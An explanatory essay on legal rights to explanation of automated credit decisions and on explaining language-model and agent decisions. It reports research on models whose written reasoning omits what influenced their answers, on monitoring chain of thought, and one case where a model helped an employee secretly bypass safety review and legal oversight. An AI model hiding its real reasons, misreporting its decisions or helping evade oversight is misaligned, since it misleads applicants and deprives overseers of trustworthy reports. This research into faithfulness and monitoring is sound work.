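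BEUC wants much more from Article 86, including explanations that help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain one. These proposals follow from the idea that people need an explanation to use their other rights. But it's hard to argue that a model's validation record is one of the "main elements" of a decision, and an employer would probably object. People would also need a regulator to complain to, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported that several countries still hadn't appointed the authorities meant to supervise certain AI systems.

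### Principal reasons in the United States

American law requires less information but is more definite about what counts as an explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This rules out the bank's statement that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'".

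The duty is limited. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short or too long. In the system Winnie Taylor described, points for residence fall and later rise, so an applicant given that reason wouldn't know whether to stay or move.

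The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select their reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. The choice could matter to the earlier applicant who got 30 points for income and six for time in the job, five short of the 41 required. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Comparison group | Average points for income | Applicant's shortfall | Average points for time in job | Applicant's shortfall |
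|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 32 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| All applicants | 38 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The main reason is time in the job under one permitted method and income under the other. With only two factors, the lender could report both. If there were 20 factors and the lender could report only four, some applicants would get different reasons depending on the method.

These methods were also designed for systems that assign points to each factor. A neural network doesn't do this, so the lender needs a technique like Shapley values to produce the points. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to confirm that the explanations are accurate,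 which may be impossible for some models.

The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing someone, but applicants no longer have a clear official statement that complexity doesn't excuse lenders from doing so. A court could reach the same conclusion from the regulation itself, but an applicant would first have to bring the case.

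Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's rules on automated decisions are both due to take effect in January 2027. California's rules, which the state's regulator finished in July 2025, will let people ask for enough information about a system's logic to understand how it used their data to produce an output about them. This is closer to the European approach than to a list of principal reasons, but the right applies only where technology replaces or nearly replaces human judgment.

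### A different default in Britain

The lender in the running example works in pounds, so British law probably governs it. On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Rijo, organisations that provide safeguards may now make significant automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. The EU's data protection authorities, by contrast, treat Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

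The British safeguards include giving people information about the decision and letting them respond to it, reach a human and contest the result. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. But British courts don't have to follow the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which came after Britain left the EU. An applicant could cite it as a sensible reading of almost identical words, and the lender could argue for a less demanding reading.

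### Can technical methods meet these duties?

In 2024 Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues compared what several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, would require of explanation methods. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them. The main weaknesses were that the explanations might be incorrect and that the methods didn't give a good estimate of how confident to be in an explanation.

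The loan formula shows why an incorrect explanation is a legal problem as well as a technical one. One version of the Shapley value attributes half of the applicant's score of −1 to the neighbourhood, which the formula never uses. A lender that relied on this version would tell the applicant that it refused them partly because of where they live. That would be a false principal reason under US law, and it would misdescribe the data "actually applied" under European law.

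Counterfactuals the lender has tested on the model are safer in this respect, but they meet only part of the European standard because they may leave out data that the lender used. A better letter would list the data used in the decision, explain how the important items affected it, and add one or two tested counterfactuals. For a model with hundreds of inputs, somebody would still have to decide which ones are important, and the letter could leave out as much about the decision as it includes.

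Górski reads the right to an explanation as including a legal justification for the refusal, which no technical method supplies. The wording of the Consumer Credit Directive gives this reading some support, because it covers the assessment of the borrower as well as the processing of data. But "logic", "significance" and "effects" all describe what happened, so a lender could explain all three accurately without justifying its decision to refuse people on £30,000.

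### Which target does each law choose?

None of these laws is consistent about what must be explained. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the GDPR right mainly covers one output and the personal data behind it, with enough about the model's procedure to make the output understandable. The Consumer Credit Directive adds how the lender used that output. Article 86 covers the whole decision, to which the model may have contributed only a little. Regulation B also covers the decision, but limits the explanation to a few factors.

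None of these laws clearly requires an explanation of the world or of the developers' choices. In the example of the lender that adds 0.5 to the score of anyone who applies on a Tuesday, European applicants could probably find out about the bonus, since it is one of the principles the lender applied. An American applicant might get "day of application" as a reason. Neither would be entitled to know why people who apply on Tuesdays might repay more often, or whether the lender checked that they do.

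Article 18(3) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive instead limits credit checks to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The day someone fills in a form is hardly a financial circumstance, so a court could forbid the Tuesday bonus without deciding whether anyone had explained it properly. The directive allows checks on income, so the £35,000 cut-off would survive, and the applicant would still have no legal right to hear why the lender chose that figure.

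## What should be explained when a language model decides?

When a lender uses a formula, an applicant can ask about a specific number in it, such as why the lender chose £35,000. Suppose the lender instead uses a language model, a neural network that generates text one piece at a time. The lender gives the model the applicant's whole file, including the form, bank statements and emails, along with written instructions that set a minimum income of £35,000. The model replies, "I recommend refusal. An income of £30,000 is too low for this loan."

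The formula used one input and produced a number. The language model can draw on any phrase in the file, and its output already contains what looks like an explanation. There are also more things to ask about:

| Target | In the loan case | Who is most likely to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "An income of £30,000 is too low" | The applicant |
| Reasoning text | The working that the model wrote before its answer | The loan officer |
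| Instructions | The minimum income and everything else in the lender's prompt | The lender and the applicant |
| Training | The examples and rewards that shaped the model | The developer |
| Internal activity | The numbers the network computed while reading the file | The developer |
| Actions | The searches and messages of a model that acts as an agent | All of them |

### Testing the reason in the letter

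The lender can't tell whether the stated reason is faithful by reading it, because "income too low" is plausible whether or not it is true. But it can edit the file and run the model again. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the lender should run each version many times. The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with an income of £30,000 and an address in a poor area | 27 |
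| Income changed to £45,000 | 26 |
| Address changed to an average area | 5 |

Here the decision depended on the address and hardly at all on the income, so the stated reason was false. European law requires the lender to describe the data it "actually applied", and a letter that repeated the stated reason would misreport that data.

As with some kinds of discrimination, the cause of a refusal may show up only if the lender changes several facts together.

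*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these tests have no fixed set of correct answers. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model's decisions change. The lender therefore has to repeat the tests whenever its supplier updates the model.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of investigation for unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, a model called Gemma misreported the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code had parameters named "max" and "min", and the mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating program renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30, so the names had caused it. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, which a lender could afford for every disputed refusal.

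Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, think a plausible explanation may be enough for someone who just wants to feel comfortable with a household robot. For compliance and accountability, they want an explanation drawn from the actual decision process. A loan refusal needs the second kind, because the applicant may spend a year acting on the reason given.

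The lender could also ask the model to name a change that would have led to approval. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own decisions. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale made the edits smaller and more like those people would choose, but less likely to change the decision. So the lender should check that the model approves the edited file before sending such advice to an applicant.

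A model's account of itself might deserve special weight if the model had information about itself that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with two small models. They trained each model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained the other model to make the same predictions from the same data. The other model's predictions were just as good. Earlier studies that used planted hints disagree on this point, and the result may not hold for larger models. Still, it gives the lender little reason to trust a model's account of itself more than an account from another model trained to predict its behaviour.

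### What the reasoning text leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A loan officer can read this text and a developer can search it for signs of trouble, so both need to know how much it omits. Researchers measure this by asking a question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the hint makes the model switch to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

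*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this test that resembles a lender's situation. It covered 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The hints were signs of a user's preferences, such as political views. They came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as in a set of emails, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it.

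Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. For every model, it did so less often when the hint came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. They calculate how often a hint has an unrecorded influence as

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records it)

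Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint. If the reasoning records the hint's influence in 80% of those answers, the influence goes unrecorded in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all answers. If the reasoning records it in only 40% of them, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. In measurements, the recording rates for hints in messages and hints from tools differed by 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

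Most of the input to a lender's model comes from documents and databases. If an email in the file shows that a manager wants fewer loans in one district, the model might follow that preference without recording that it did. The experiments involved matters of opinion rather than loans, and other language models judged the reasoning, so the exact rates may not apply to lending.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports more encouraging results for hints that require calculation. All eleven models it tested sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though some did so much more than others. Most of them rarely did so when they had to calculate something to use the hint, presumably because they needed to write out the steps. This finding is less useful for detecting discrimination, since a model can react to a name or an address without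 calculating anything.

The newest models may also need less written reasoning to solve problems. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

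Many of these tests follow a design that Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic used in 2025. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion, the model's own earlier answer and improperly obtained information. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so reasoning that is long and looks careful isn't necessarily complete.

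Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Part of this spread may come from the scoring method, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the large ones suggest a lender should test the model it plans to use.

Applicants usually see only the final answer, which may reveal even less than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. In 55.4% of them, words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. The first figure is uncertain because the models might have chosen some of those wrong answers without the hint, and matching keywords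 is a crude test, but it is still far larger than the second. A lender that sends applicants only the answer and deletes the reasoning may be destroying the better evidence of how the model reached its decision.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A language model's written reasoning may include everything relevant and still not describe how the model reached its answer. Fazl Barez and others argued in 2025 that reasoning text is not in itself an explanation, because it can differ from the computation that produces the answer.

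Researchers can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changes, as Tamera Lanham and others did with Claude models in 2023. They can also insert an error and see whether it affects the answer. For example, the lender could change a line of the reasoning to "this applicant earns £50,000". If the model still recommends refusal, either it didn't rely on that line or it used the correct figure from the file.

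*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which uses planted errors, argues that the role of a model's reasoning text depends on how hard the task is. Comparing an income with a minimum is easy, so the lender's model may not need the text at all. It would rely on the text more for a complicated business loan with accounts from several companies.

The lender can't substitute the model's accuracy for such tests, because *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It also found that answers tended to be less faithful when the model was more uncertain, so a lender might check the reasoning most carefully in borderline cases.

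Reasoning text is still useful as evidence. If the applicant's address appears in it as a ground for refusal, the loan officer has good reason to stop and investigate. But the officer can conclude very little from the address not appearing, since it may still have affected the decision.

### Specifying the target first

The question "why did the model recommend refusal?" doesn't specify which of these targets it means. Wang (May 2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar complaint about research on human decisions. Researchers increasingly use language models to predict what people will choose and to write accounts of why. Wang argues that accurate predictions and plausible accounts are not enough to explain a decision.

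Suppose a language model correctly predicts 90% of a loan officer's decisions and writes that the officer avoids lending to people with unstable jobs. A system with two unconnected parts could do the same. One part would predict the decisions from patterns in old files, and the other would make up a plausible explanation for each prediction. Every explanation could be wrong without making the predictions less accurate.

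Wang therefore sets four requirements. Researchers must specify what the account is about, such as the officer's preferences, a rule the officer follows or the information the officer looks at. They must show that the account passes a test that a made-up account would fail. The test must suit the subject of the account, and the conclusion must not go beyond the people and tasks they studied. To test whether the officer pays attention to job history, researchers could track the officer's eye movements or hide the job history in some files. To test whether the officer follows a particular rule, they need cases in which that rule and its rivals lead to different decisions.

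A defender of language models could reply that an account explains a decision if it helps someone understand or contest it. Wang accepts this for practical purposes but distinguishes it from finding out what produced the decision. For the refused applicant, the two are hard to separate, because a plausible but false account of the refusal may feel helpful but will lead the applicant to contest the wrong thing.

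Wang's paper is mostly about accounts of people and treats a model's faithfulness to its own computation as a separate issue. But the demand to specify the target also applies to a model's account of itself, because nobody can test a claim without knowing what it is about. "The income was too low" could mean that the figure in the file made the difference, that the lender's instruction did, or that training had taught the model to associate low incomes with refusal. The lender can test the first by changing the figure and the second by deleting the instruction, but the third requires evidence about training. An account that lists income, debts and job history together is hard to refute, because one of them will probably turn out to matter.

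Models are easier to test than people in one respect. The lender can give the model the same file again with one fact changed, and nothing carries over from the first attempt, whereas a loan officer would remember the file.

### Instructions and training

The instructions are often the most useful thing to explain to the lender, because the lender wrote them and can change them. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The investigation attributed this to a line in the instructions telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Few people would predict that effect from reading the line, so a lender has to test how its instructions affect the model.

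Applicants could also use the instructions. They can plan around the £35,000 minimum or object to it, and the lender can publish it without revealing anything about the network. But a published instruction is informative only if the model follows it. In the example where the address decided the case, an applicant who raised their income to £45,000 would probably have been refused again.

An explanation of a model's training is most useful to its developer. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explaining how a model used the facts it was given from explaining how training produced the model. They think researchers neglect the second, though it can suggest where else a mistake will occur. For example, Karvonen and colleagues describe an investigation into a model that answered an English question in Russian. The cause was a batch of training examples in which the questions had been translated into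 English but the answers had not, and the developer could then repair them. A lender that rents its model from another company usually can't inspect the training data, and a loan applicant couldn't do anything with it.

### Looking inside the network

While a language model reads the loan file, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These may contain information that appears in neither the reasoning nor the answer, and a developer would examine them to answer what Zednik calls *how* questions. Sheh and Monteath note that someone could print out all of a network's activations and the fixed numbers it learned in training. The printout would be a true record of the computation, but nobody could understand it.

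*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to translate activations into ordinary language. One language model describes some activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions but doesn't directly reward faithful ones.

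The descriptions can reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation, which might be useful to an inspector. Suppose the lender removes applicants' sex from its files, but a description shows that the model has inferred it from their purchases. The inspector would know that discrimination was possible, but not whether the model had used the inference. To check, the inspector would have to change the purchases and see whether the recommendation changed.

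Karvonen and colleagues tested how well this method and two others support conclusions about causes. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the translation method. The team gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three methods improved its predictions. The translated descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

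The tools are still useful. They have helped researchers discover hidden behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They are most valuable when editing the prompt can't reveal the cause, and this experiment covered only causes that editing could reveal. Anyone at the lender can edit the refused applicant's file, so the simpler test seems better in that case.

Interpretability researchers' goals have also changed. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't think they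 are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, is more hopeful about complete accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most of the neurons in even the largest models. His working hypothesis is that early networks looked tangled mainly because of ordinary design problems that developers can fix. If he is right, developers and inspectors would have much better material for explanations, but someone would still have to turn an account of many neurons into a reason that an applicant could use.

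### Which step led to the refusal?

A language model that acts as an agent does more than read a file. Suppose the lender's agent goes through these steps:

1. It reads on the form that the applicant earns £36,000.
2. It searches a payroll database, which returns £30,000 for someone else with the same name.
3. It delegates the bank statements to a second model, whose summary leaves out ten years of rent paid on time.
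4. It applies the £35,000 minimum and sends a refusal.

If the applicant asks why, the agent may answer that an income of £30,000 is below the minimum. That is faithful to the last step, but the mistake happened earlier. To find it, the lender can rerun the process with one thing changed each time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The database returns £36,000 | Approval |
| The summary includes the rent | Refusal |
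| The instructions set the minimum at £30,000 | Approval |

Two of the changes reverse the decision. The applicant needs to know about the wrong record, which they can ask the lender to correct. The developer needs to know why the agent accepted the record without checking the date of birth. The lender also needs to know about the second model's omission, which didn't affect this decision but could change the next one. If it did, the lender would have to examine how the agent delegated the work, including what it asked the second model to look for.

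An agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for a log of its actions. Gema and colleagues found that reasoning is less likely to record the influence of information that arrives through a tool, as the database result did.

Some agents follow explicit rules, which makes them easier to explain. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules nurses and receives penalty points for each rule it breaks. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. Suppose a nurse who prefers days asks why she has to work one night. If nobody else is available and the night shift would have two nurses instead of the required three, leaving her off would add 5 + 1 = 6 points, compared with 3 for ignoring her preference. The program can explain that it gave her the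 shift because the hospital would otherwise have been short of staff that night.

This kind of explanation names the rule that mattered and compares the decision with the alternative the nurse had in mind. It works because the penalties determine the schedule. A language model's instructions aren't guaranteed to determine its decision, so a lender that wants to cite a rule has to check that changing the rule changes the decision.

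In *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, Dominik and Drechsler (2026) derive explanations from a written description of how a system should behave. They demonstrate the idea on a computer processor, but it is also appealing for agents because their owners often already have written procedures. However, the explanation may describe the procedure instead of what happened. If the lender's procedure requires the agent to match dates of birth, an explanation based on it would report that check even if the agent skipped it.

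Rerunning the steps avoids this problem if the lender has kept the prompts, the database results and the version of each model. Even then, the agent may act differently the second time. If it approves the loan in 12 of 30 reruns of the unchanged file, the refusal was partly due to chance. The applicant then has a strong case for another review, but wouldn't know that from a letter that gave only a reason for the refusal.
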